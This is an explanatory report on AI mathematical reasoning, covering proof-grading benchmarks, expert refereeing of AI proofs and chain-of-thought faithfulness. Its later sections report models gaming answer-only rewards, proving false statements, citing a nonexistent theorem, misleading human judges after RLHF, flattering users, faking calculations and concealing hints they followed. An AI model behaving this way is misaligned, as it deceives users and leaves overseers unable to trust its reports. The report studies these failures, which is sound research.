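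Human marking errors cannot explain a loss as large as o3's. Two judges marked about a tenth of the corpus and agreed on 90.4% of it. If they erred independently, each was wrong about 5% of the time, since 0.95² + 0.05² is roughly 0.904.

The o3 result is the kind of evidence needed for the bolder claim about real AI systems, because the model gave correct answers but, on the same problems, gave arguments that experts found faulty. It may have reached some of those answers by better reasoning than it wrote down, but that is a separate question. Gemini's much smaller loss shows that the gap varied between language models even then.

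### How far the gap has closed

In July 2025 a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), where contestants must write full proofs. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, describe IMO-Bench, the set of tests that the company used along the way. It has 400 problems with short answers, which experts altered so that models could not rely on memory, and 60 that require proofs. Human experts marked the proofs from 0 to 7. The scores, as percentages, include these:

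| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think (IMO gold) | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8 | 83.8 | 37.6 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60.8 | 29.0 | 3.8 |

The columns use different problems, so subtracting one from another doesn't measure the gap between answers and proofs. But a model's score on final answers was clearly a poor guide to its score on proofs. Grok 4 scored higher than GPT-5 on answers but lower on both sets of proofs. DeepSeek R1 was 19 points behind the gold-medal model on answers and 62 points behind on advanced proofs.

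Familiar problems can also inflate a proof score. Grok 4 Heavy, a more powerful version of Grok 4, scored 76.2% on the advanced set's six problems from the 2025 USA olympiad, but 11.1% on eighteen previously unpublished problems. The gold-medal model scored 69.0% on the olympiad problems and 61.1% on the unpublished ones, so its ability carried over to new problems.

The best result for the same six problems in *Proof or Bluff?* was 30%. Some of the difference between that and 69.0% is noise, so it is a poor measure of how much proof-writing improved in the few months between the studies. On these problems o3 scored 22% in the earlier study and 52% in the later one, while the May version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 30% and then 0%. The two teams used different prompts and graders, and six problems is a small sample. The gold-medal model's lead within IMO-Bench is better evidence of progress, because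 the same team graded all the models on thirty advanced problems.

By 2026 the gap had closed in two areas, one of which was short proofs in elementary logic. In May, Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) reported in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* that Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote valid proofs for 99% of such problems, once a checking program had repaired small notation errors. GPT-4o, a leading model when they began the work in late 2024, managed 15%. Arkoudas and Batzoglou consider it settled that these systems can reason.

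The other area is formally checked mathematics. A system that has to submit a Lean proof gets no credit for a true theorem with a faulty argument, because Lean's kernel rejects the argument. In 2025 this requirement still severely limited what systems could prove. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could prove almost 83% of a sample of undergraduate competition problems in ordinary prose, while the best publicly available model for formal proofs solved under 19% of the benchmark the sample came from. The Riemann proof shows how much that has changed. Claude helped produce a valid argument far beyond olympiad level, and the full argument exists only as code.

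It is still unknown how often the newest models support a right answer with a bad argument in unchecked prose. The double-marked figures all cover models from 2025 or earlier. Someone would have to mark current models' arguments to find out, since a high final-answer score is compatible with a loss of 8% or of 30%.

### Finding errors and avoiding them

Checking a proof should be easier than writing one, because a checker can follow the steps in order while a writer has to search for them. To compare the two abilities, Arkoudas and Batzoglou used a logical notation simple enough to explain in a prompt and had a program do all the marking. They also scored a third ability, filling in missing steps.

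Their harder logic problems are disguised puzzles, for instance about colouring graphs or about odd and even totals. To test checking, they took correct proofs of such problems and altered a step in 53 of them. A model got credit only if it identified the faulty step. The gaps came from chains of equations, a different kind of problem. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Model | Writes a hard proof | Finds the error in a faulty one | Fills a gap |
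|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72 | 88 | 82 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 64 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | 75 | 41 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38 | 91 | 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 | 67 | 40 |

All five models found errors more often than they wrote valid proofs, but the better proof writers were not always the better checkers. Gemini 3 Pro was the best checker but among the weaker writers, while GPT-5.2 was the second-best writer and the worst checker. Checking scores were higher on the full set of 300 proofs, up to 96%, but 247 of those proofs were correct, so a model that approved every proof would have scored 82%.

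While writing a proof, GPT-5.2 inferred a statement A from "A or B", an elementary error. Arkoudas and Batzoglou collected 928 faulty steps from proofs by nine leading models, one from each proof, and asked the model that had written each step whether its conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps. They also gave correct counterexamples and rated the errors as easy to spot, which suggests that they weren't simply rejecting everything.

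Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In the Open Proof Corpus, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly, against 85% to 88% of those by other models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini were also least accurate when judging their own proofs. The two findings are compatible because these models judged whole proofs, while the nine models looked at single steps. A model may recognize that a step is invalid once someone points to it, yet miss it in a page of its own plausible prose. If so, a model that gives a faulty argument may still have the knowledge to correct it but have failed to use it.

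Whether models can replace human graders depends on what the grader has to decide. In the Open Proof Corpus test, GPT-5 correctly judged whether a proof was right or wrong 89.3% of the time, close to the 90.4% agreement between human judges. Rejecting every proof would have scored 64%. But when Luong and colleagues asked models to sort olympiad proofs into four grades of quality, with roughly equal numbers in each, the best model put only 54% in the right grade.

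The most recent study, *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, uses an even finer scale, from 0 to 7. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors, such as using a lemma without justifying it, in correct solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad. This produced 48 flawed or partly flawed solutions for models to mark. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and being four marks out counts sixteen times as much as being one mark out. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The models stayed below 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best model reached 0.53 without them.

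The sample is small, and at least one of the models, Gemini 3 Pro, already had a successor. Part of the shortfall also came from the grading method. When Gemini 3 Pro first wrote an argument for every possible mark and then selected the fairest one, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.45 to 0.63.

Even imperfect checking helps a model that writes proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini write eight proofs for each problem in a hard set. A single attempt was correct 26% of the time. When o4-mini compared its proofs in pairs, as in a tournament, and submitted the winner, that proof was correct 47% of the time.

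### What training rewards

Reasoning models may produce faulty arguments partly because of how companies train them. After a model has learnt to continue text, developers often give it problems with known answers, let it make many attempts, and adjust it so that successful attempts become more likely. If they check only the final answer, an attempt that reaches it through a faulty argument is reinforced just like one with a sound argument.

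Suppose that a model makes eight attempts at the problem about the product abc. One attempt proves the result by averaging, five use the shortcut, and two get the wrong answer. A common training method, GRPO, compares the reward for each attempt with the average for the group:

| Attempt | Reward for the answer | Relative to average | Reward for a valid proof | Relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
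| Averaging (1 attempt) | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.875 |
| Shortcut (5 attempts) | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.125 |
| Wrong answer (2 attempts) | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.125 |

A reward for answers strengthens each use of the shortcut exactly as much as the proof, and there are five times as many of them. A reward for valid proofs strengthens only the proof. (GRPO normally also rescales these numbers, which doesn't change their signs.)

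The shortcut would fail on the problem about squares. But a model could learn to avoid that mistake without learning to prove anything, for example by trying a few other values before it answers. This is a sensible way to find a maximum, and it would raise the final-answer score. It still gives no reason why an untried value could not produce a larger result.

Petrov and colleagues saw apparent traces of such training. Models often found a pattern in small cases and asserted that it always held. Many also boxed a final answer, as training had taught them to, when the problem didn't call for one. One olympiad problem asked for all whole numbers with a certain property. The model QwQ correctly worked out that these were the even numbers, but its reasoning about what belonged in the box became confused, and it gave the single answer 2. These observations fit the explanation but don't prove it,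 because the study did not compare otherwise identical models that had received different rewards.

The obvious remedy is to reward models for their arguments. Luong and colleagues cite earlier work by Hunter Lightman and others, who supervised each step of a model's reasoning instead of only its outcome and got better results on a standard benchmark. But it is hard to find enough reliable graders. Human grading is expensive, though it can be used to train a model to grade instead. Dekoninck and colleagues used their judges' verdicts to train a small model with eight billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Its grading accuracy rose from 71% to 84%, and to 88% when it took a majority vote over five tries. It also improved on proofs from other sources, but by less.

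Such training may teach less than it seems to. Ospanov and colleagues trained two models on solutions with planted errors. The smaller model's agreement with the correct marks rose from 0.02 to 0.35 when it had a model solution and a marking scheme to compare with, but only from 0.06 to 0.07 without them. The model had apparently learnt to compare a proof with a correct one, which is useful for marking exams. It still could hardly find errors unaided, as it would need to do when checking a new theorem, which has no model solution.

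A model trained against a weak grader can also learn to write whatever that grader scores highly. In *Proof or Bluff?*, o3-mini gave QwQ's solutions an average of 23.8 out of 42, while human experts gave them 1.2. Using o3-mini's marks as rewards would have encouraged bad proofs that look good, which is arguably worse than not grading the argument at all.

Lean's kernel checks proofs much more strictly. A formal theorem about abc has to cover all non-negative numbers with sum 3, so the kernel will reject a proof that covers only the case 1, 1 and 1. Developers can run the kernel on millions of attempts without paying experts, and good style does not affect the result. But the reward still depends on someone having stated the theorem correctly, and it applies only to the formal proof. If the model also writes a prose version, the reward gives it no incentive to make the two match, and the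 Navier–Stokes case shows that they can differ.

### Full marks without an explanation

Suppose a model is trained until it gets full marks for every proof. In IMO-Bench, 7 points mean that a solution is "fully correct, rigorous, and complete". Both school proofs that the first n numbers add up to n(n + 1)/2 would get 7, whether or not philosophers consider the inductive one explanatory. Zagier's one-sentence proof would also get 7 if the grader accepted that its routine checks could be left to the reader. Some newer tests grade exposition separately, but ordinary proof scoring does not.

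The product problem has a second valid proof, which starts from this identity:

x³ + y³ + z³ − 3xyz = ½(x + y + z)((x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²)

If x, y and z are the cube roots of a, b and c, the right-hand side of the identity is never negative. So a + b + c is at least three times the cube root of abc, and since a + b + c is 3, abc is at most 1. Anyone can confirm the identity by multiplying out, but may still not know where it came from, or why the largest sum of squares does not also occur when the numbers are equal. A grader would give both proofs 7 points, but the averaging argument answers the second question directly, because the same change raises the product and lowers the sum of squares.

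A program that marks formal proofs takes even less account of the difference between showing that something is true and explaining why. One of the hard logic problems in the study by Arkoudas and Batzoglou was a long list of formulas about variables with names like A13 and A14. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised that the formulas described a graph whose points had to be coloured with three colours, with joined points in different colours. It noted that this was impossible because four of the points were all joined to one another, then set out to derive the contradiction formally by going through the possible colours case by case. The note about the four points explains well why the formulas contradict one another, but the program marks only the list of cases.

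## Tests that ask a model to explain

A mathematician who reads a correct proof may remark on things a checking program doesn't assess, such as the lack of any hint about why the steps are there. The First Proof project has collected many such remarks. It gives AI systems research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published, and asks experts to referee the solutions much as they would for a journal.

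### Ten unpublished problems

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's first formal benchmark, which ran from March to June 2026. Every contributor had a complete solution to their problem of at most eight pages. Before the test, the contributors tried their problems on several leading models for up to thirty minutes, and the models solved none of the ten.

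Four systems then had 24 hours to work on the problems without human help. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call public models many times and combine the results. One harness, ProofCouncil, came mostly from ETH Zurich, and UCLA and Princeton supplied the other two. The systems produced 39 solutions, because a technical fault left ProofCouncil one solution short. Two or three experts read each solution, which was labelled with an animal name to hide which system had written it.

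The editors rated five solutions essentially flawless, twelve as needing only minor revisions, and three as needing major revisions. They rejected the other nineteen. If the first two ratings count as passes, seven of the ten problems had a passing solution from at least one system.

The editors instructed referees to pass any comprehensible and correct solution with a rating of at least "minor revisions", "however bad the exposition or citations". The ratings therefore mainly measure whether the proofs are correct, and the evidence about explanation is in the referees' comments.

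### Correct proofs that hide their ideas

Two systems produced essentially flawless solutions to Problem 6, which is about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. One followed the same general strategy as the human solution but, a referee wrote, "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out". A referee of the other found it routine to check but of little use for "conceptual organization and insight". In these referees' judgement, both solutions proved the theorem but did little to show why it is true.

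ProofCouncil's solution to Problem 1 includes a description, midway through, of the strategy for the rest of the proof. One referee called it "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description of what's going on". The proof is still correct because none of its technical steps depend on this description, but a reader who wanted only the idea would have looked there first. On the same problem, the UCLA system's writing was so pedantic that referees lost the train of thought, while they thought ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's was slightly better than a typical human author's.

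A recurring complaint was that solutions explained routine steps in great detail and rushed through the hard ones. Tao finds the same pattern in AI-written mathematics. One solution to Problem 9 explains that (d − 1) − b = d − b − 1. ChatGPT's solution to Problem 8 is clear until the crucial step, where it gives a vague paragraph about standard arguments and cites works unrelated to the claim.

In at least one of these failures, the system had identified the hard step, which Avigad counts as a sign of understanding. In Problem 5, about a randomly disturbed heat equation, ChatGPT called one claim the "key point" but supported it with a misquoted theorem. The argument needed a property to hold everywhere, and the theorem guarantees it only almost everywhere. ProofCouncil solved the same problem by a new route that impressed all three referees, but they complained that it proved its key step,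 the first lemma, without first saying that it was important.

A system that lacks an explanation can also miss part of the result. In Problem 3, coins land heads with probability p and have weights that add up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights are. The value 0.4 fails because, with three equal weights, the heads weigh at least 0.4 only if two or more coins land heads, which happens with probability 0.352.

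ProofCouncil proved that the inequality holds when p is 1/k for any whole number k, and when p is 2/k for k of at least 6. Its main tool was a criterion about colourings that, after a trivial rescaling, is a case of a partly proved conjecture by Manickam, Miklós and Singhi. Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov, who contributed the problem, had noticed a link to that conjecture and used it to prove the inequality for every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They considered the link the most important part of their argument. ProofCouncil did not connect its criterion with the conjecture, so it did not prove the inequality for every p in that range.

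It is hard to say how unusual any of this is, because nobody mixed the human solutions in with the others for blind refereeing. One referee had checked each human solution for clarity beforehand, and some contributors had revised theirs. Many published papers also explain the easy parts at too much length.

### A separate mark for exposition

For the next batch, in October 2026, the organisers had the explanation marked separately. About thirty referees gave scores for correctness, exposition and attribution, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the correctness scale as −1 to 1, with a pass mark of 0.5.

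ProofCouncil, now built mainly on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten new problems, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. But First Proof (2026) called exposition "generally weak" and reported that a third of ProofCouncil's responses had negative average scores. Only one of its ten solutions failed on correctness, so at least two correct ones must have had negative scores. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that the same system received full marks for exposition on four other submissions. So it can explain a research-level proof well but doesn't do so reliably.

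The two batches had different problems and marking schemes, so comparing them cannot show whether exposition improved between June and October. First Proof judged that citation did improve. Referees found the citations adequate in four of GPT-6 Astra's solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's, which suggests that some of the weakness comes from how people use a model rather than from what it can do.

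Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects to the project's funding. AI companies donated to it, and some of the money went into research grants for the referees who judged those companies' products. This is a reasonable worry about the pass rates, although the referees did not know which system's work they were reading. It is less of a worry about the exposition marks, because referees who wanted to please the companies would have been unlikely to give negative marks.

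### Questions about a proof

Each system had one attempt at each problem and no further interaction, so referees could not ask follow-up questions. The marks therefore reflect only what the systems wrote unprompted, not what they could have explained if asked.

Teachers have a more direct method. Juan Pablo Mejía Ramos and four colleagues (2012), in *An Assessment Model for Proof Comprehension in Undergraduate Mathematics*, distinguish seven kinds of question that one can ask a student about a proof. Zagier's proof about sums of two squares can illustrate them:

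| What the question tests | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of terms | Which triples are there for p = 5? | only (1, 1, 1) |
| Logical status | Does the proof assume that some triple has y = z? | no, it derives this |
| Justification | If Zagier's rule leaves a triple in place, why is x = 1? | x divides the prime p |
| Summary | What is the main idea? | an odd number of triples can't all pair off |
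| Structure | What does Zagier's rule contribute? | it shows that the number of triples is odd |
| Transfer | Why is a number n with an odd number of divisors a square? | pairing each divisor d with n/d must leave one where d = n/d |
| Examples | Which triple gives the squares for p = 17? | (1, 2, 2), so 17 = 1² + 4² |

The first three kinds concern single lines of the proof, and the other four concern the whole proof. A student who has only checked the steps may well manage the first three and get stuck on the fourth. The list also includes several of the abilities that Hills and Avigad describe.

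A language model's correct answers on such a test are hard to interpret, because its training text probably contains many discussions of Zagier's proof, and the question about divisors is a textbook exercise. The model may have read the answers, whereas a student who gets them right has usually just met the proof. An informative test would have to ask about unpublished proofs.

One First Proof problem worked as a transfer question of this kind. Richard Schwartz had proved that a smooth paper Möbius band must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. In Problem 2, he asked for the same limit for surfaces made of flat triangles that may be stretched in one direction and squeezed in another. He phrased it so that a system could not just quote his published theorem. It would have to find its own proof, or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand the argument and adapt it to the new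 surfaces. Three of the four systems adapted it correctly. Two of them copied his labels without citing the paper, which would be plagiarism for a human author. Their answers are still decent evidence that they could use his proof as well as repeat it, because the original proof would not have fitted the new surfaces.

Outside mathematics, Kristian González Barman, Sascha Caron, Tom Claassen and Henk de Regt (2024) proposed a similar scheme in *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines*. They treat understanding as an ability to perform certain tasks, which they sort into three levels. Aristotle's planets can illustrate the levels. The first covers facts, such as whether planets twinkle. The second covers explanations, such as why they don't. The third covers what would happen under other conditions, such as whether the stars would twinkle for someone standing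 on the moon. They would not, because the moon has no air to disturb their light.

The order follows Woodward's criterion and has the same weakness, which is that some systems can answer what-if questions by recalculating. The 2024 paper offers a framework for building a benchmark, but not a finished benchmark with scores for current models. The quality of any such benchmark would depend heavily on who wrote the third-level questions. If those questions were too familiar, a model could recall the answers at all three levels.

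### Good definitions, bad examples

Some models give an excellent explanation and then fail to apply it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*. The title refers to the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Mancoridis and colleagues base their definition of Potemkin understanding on why short exams work for people. Suppose that people misunderstand the word "prime" in only two ways: some think it means any odd number above 1, and others get everything right except that they include 1. Asking whether 9 and 1 are prime then exposes both misunderstandings, because the first group accepts 9 and the second accepts 1. Anyone who rejects both numbers must have the concept. The researchers call such a set of questions a *keystone*. But a model might reject 1 and 9 and still accept 8,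 which neither group would do. A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but makes mistakes on other questions about the concept.

In their best-known example, GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to fill a gap in a four-line poem in that scheme, it chose a word that did not rhyme. It also answered correctly, when asked, that the word did not rhyme.

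The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time both at producing an example and at editing one. When sorting examples from non-examples, they got slightly more than a quarter of the items wrong. The published rate for sorting is 55% because it uses a scale on which 100% is the result expected from guessing.

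These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their rates may not hold for current systems. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found the same pattern in a set of models that included some from 2026, which also broke rules that they could apply when asked. But the study collected only steps that were already wrong, so it does not show how often this happens.

One objection is that people do this too. A logic student may recite a rule and misapply it a minute later, and teachers don't conclude that the student has some inhuman failure of understanding. On this view, defining a concept is weak evidence of understanding even in people, and the study may have found an ordinary gap between stating a rule and using it.

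This objection is partly right. Measuring how far models differ from people would require giving the same items to people who had just stated the definition correctly. But the objection does not justify inferring a good grasp from a good explanation. If people who can recite a rule often misapply it, examiners should not rely on recitation for people either.

### Right for the wrong reason, and the reverse

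Stating a definition is a fairly weak form of explanation. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (March 2026) asked a language model for reasons instead, in two tasks with outcomes a computer could measure. The model had to speed up a program and, separately, improve the training of a neural network. In each round it received some measurements, chose a change and stated a hypothesis about why the change would help. Chacón Sartori then recorded whether the change improved the result and whether the measurements moved as the hypothesis implied.

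| Task | Change improved the result | Explanation fitted the measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program | 72% | 41% |
| Training a neural network | 60% | 90% |

If both columns describe the same rounds, then in at least 31% of rounds in the first task, the model made a successful change but gave a reason that did not fit. In at least 30% of rounds in the second task, it gave a reason that fitted, but its change failed.

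In one run of the first task, the model proposed to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.17%, so something else had produced the gain. In one round of the second task, the model correctly diagnosed that a new training method had made the network unstable. It capped the size of each adjustment in response, but the network's error rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

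Chacón Sartori attributes the contrast to how much the model could observe. Little of a processor's inner workings is visible, so the model relied instead on rules of thumb from its training text, which often work whether or not the stated reason applies. A neural network's errors are directly visible, which makes diagnosis easier but does not determine what to do next.

The first result is close to the case this report is about, a system that picks out what works but is wrong about why. It should be read with caution, because an explanation counted as correct if the right measurement moved, which can happen by coincidence, and a correct explanation could fail if the effect was too small to register. Chacón Sartori puts the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. The 90% is also less impressive than it looks, because a model that can see a measurement spike can answer partly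 by reporting the spike. The tasks differed in other ways too, such as offering 12 options in one case and 24 in the other. Chacón Sartori claims only that a model can be good at picking out what works and bad at explaining why, or the reverse, and the data support that.

### Asked to prove something false

A why-question presupposes that its topic is true, so a good explainer has to notice when it is false. Suppose someone asks a model to prove that a² + b² + c² is at most 3 whenever a, b and c are non-negative and add up to 3. The model should answer that the statement is false, since 3, 0 and 0 give 9. A model that supplies a proof has failed to verify the statement and has explained something false.

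Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev (2025) built a benchmark, *BrokenMath*, from recent competition problems. They used a language model to turn the problems into plausible false statements and had an expert review the results. GPT-5, the best of the models they tested, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Models did this more often on problems whose original versions they could not solve. Changes to the prompt and extra training reduced the rate but did not eliminate it.

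First Proof gives some later evidence but no comparable rate. Problem 7 is whether a certain space is contractible, meaning it can be shrunk continuously to a point. The mathematicians who invented the space spent two or three hours trying to prove a result in that direction before finding a counterexample. All four AI systems also found counterexamples. On Problems 1 and 8, however, the Princeton system argued for the wrong answer. These questions were neutral, so they test whether a system can find the truth, not whether it will contradict a user's false assumption.

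ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was given a more demanding prompt, supplied by OpenAI, which included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". On Problem 4, which no system solved, it stated a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who contributed the problem. That paper contains no such theorem. The prompt may have contributed to the error by leaving no acceptable way to report that no proof had been found, but one case cannot show that it did.

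The third batch changed this incentive by giving a blank solution zero and allowing a wrong one to score below zero. Siege, Anthropic's entry, submitted no solution for five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five.

### Who marks the explanation?

The second batch needed thirty experts to grade 39 solutions, and few developers can afford that each time they change a model. Many therefore use another language model as the judge, but if the judge checks only the final result, the test goes back to scoring final answers. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* used a model to grade solutions to the third-batch problems by comparing their final statements with the published ones, without reviewing the proofs.

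Judges that do read the arguments vary a great deal. *QEDBench* (2026) compared AI judges with human experts on university-level proofs and found that some of the AI judges were much too generous. Llama 4 Maverick's marks were on average 0.36 higher than the experts', who gave the best model's proofs 0.91 on the same scale. Marks this inflated make it hard to tell a good proof from a mediocre one.

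*SnapJudge* (2026) tries to make the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, more severe by telling it to assume that the proof has a problem and to rate how bad the problem is. The judge must copy the faulty passage word for word, which makes it harder to invent a defect. The test used proofs from withdrawn conference papers. When a proof in which human reviewers had found a flaw was compared with one they had called correct, the flawed proof got the worse rating 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This is useful for ranking many proofs but too unreliable for judging any one of them.

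*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) turns First Proof's referee reports into a test for AI graders. The graders can search the web, but the sites where they could look up the verdicts are blocked. This test also concerns errors, so a grader could get a perfect score without being able to tell which of two correct proofs had its conceptual underpinnings removed.

The closest evidence on softer qualities comes from research proposals. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas for qualities such as importance and novelty. The experts' scores had an average correlation of 0.57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with theirs. On soundness, however, the model agreed with the experts less than they agreed with one another. If this carries over to explanations, an AI judge may predict fairly well whether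 experts will like an explanation, but less well whether it is sound.

Length can mislead judges too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained lists and padded each with a rephrased copy of its own list. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version in 21 cases and GPT-4 in two. By contrast, the mathematicians who compared nine proofs about a cubic equation preferred a short proof to a more detailed version of the same argument. Newer judges probably resist such padding, but they may still mistake a proof that spells out routine steps at length for a thorough one.

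Models trained on human approval can also mislead human judges. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models this way, using a standard method that makes highly rated answers more likely. They then gave people three to ten minutes to judge the models' answers to questions about long texts and to programming problems. Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and by 18 on the programs. Some of the trained models invented supporting evidence, and some wrote tangled code that passed the simple tests a hurried person would run.

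Nobody had asked these models to deceive, and the effect also appeared in a released product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users and endorsed their mistakes. The company later said that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal had weakened the part of the signal that limited flattery.

More time and expertise help, which is a reason to use expert referees like First Proof's. They caught a theorem that ChatGPT had misquoted in its solution to Problem 5, in the step it had called the key point, but Abouzaid and colleagues say a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. Rewarding the model according to non-experts' ratings would have encouraged it to write more solutions like that one.

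## Whether a model's explanation states its own reasons

Someone who asks a model *why did you say so?* wants to know how it reached its answer. Expert referees can judge from the text whether the model's argument is right, but not whether the model used that argument to reach its answer.

An explanation is *faithful* if it states what produced the answer, and *plausible* if it convinces its readers. It is *correct* if it states what makes the answer true, whether or not the system used it or anyone believes it. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the explanations language models give of themselves are highly plausible, but that their faithfulness is doubtful.

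### One answer, two methods, two explanations

Suppose that four programs all answer that 9 divides 123,456,789. Two of them add up the digits. The other two look only at the last digit and answer "yes" whenever it is 9. Each program also prints a reason:

| How the program decided | The reason it prints | Correct? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| added up the digits | the digits add up to 45 | yes | yes |
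| looked at the last digit | the digits add up to 45 | yes | no |
| looked at the last digit | the number ends in 9 | no | yes |
| added up the digits | the number ends in 9 | no | no |

The program that looks at the last digit but cites the sum of the digits gives a true explanation that played no part in its answer. If it cited the last digit instead, its explanation would be faithful but wrong, because the same method would give a wrong answer for 19, which also ends in 9, and the explanation of that answer would still be faithful.

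How plausible each of the four is depends on the reader. The false rule that numbers ending in 9 are divisible by 9 resembles the true rule that numbers ending in 5 are divisible by 5, so someone who has never met the digit rule may find the false rule more convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a layperson may be convinced by an explanation that a doctor would recognise as nonsense.

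One can find out which of these programs are faithful by reading their code. Nobody can read a language model this way, so researchers have had to find other methods.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

The most direct method is to trace what happens inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) does this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers approximated parts of the network with *features*, units of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how the features influenced one another. They then suppressed or swapped features in the original model to test whether its output changed as the map predicted.

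Researchers found that the model used two parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path roughly estimated the sum as near 92. The other computed only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. They traced the answer again within this longer conversation and found the same two paths as before.

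The model's reply is a good explanation of why 36 + 59 = 95. It is partly faithful, because the method it describes and the method the model used both rely on the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5. But the researchers found no sign of the carrying it describes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people have written, but has to work out for itself how to do arithmetic "in its head".

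The evidence for the two paths is stronger than the evidence that the model did nothing else. In another text, the model had to work out the year in which a volume of a journal appeared, and the last-digit feature for 6 + 9 was active again. Replacing it with the one for 9 + 9 changed the model's answer from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit. But Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried and misses much of the computation even then, so it could have missed some carrying.

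In this example the explanation came after the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the model can use what it has written. The same model's chains of thought were sometimes faithful to its internal computation. It wrote that the square root of 0.64 was 0.8, and the researchers could see the square root of 64 represented inside it. But when it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it couldn't work out, it wrote that it had done a calculation, and the researchers found no trace of one.

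In another version of the cosine problem, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. The model divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine, which is actually about 0.755. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the supposed calculation changed to match. In the square-root problem, the model always gave 8 as the root of 64, whatever the user suggested.

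### Following a hint without mentioning it

Tracing takes hours of work even for a short prompt. Hint experiments take much less because they only require comparing answers. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

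In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method of putting cues in a model's prompt and checking whether its explanation mentions them. In some prompts, the answers to the worked examples were always in the same position, and in others an authority figure suggested an answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that both kinds of cue influenced the models, but their explanations never mentioned them.

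Those models had no special training in reasoning. In 2025 a team at Anthropic led by Yanda Chen repeated the experiment on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six kinds of hint on questions from two standard benchmarks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Models trained further to exploit hints for reward mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

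Young used similar hints to test twelve reasoning models whose weights are public. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer, and in 10,276 cases a model switched to it. The chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size made little difference to this rate.

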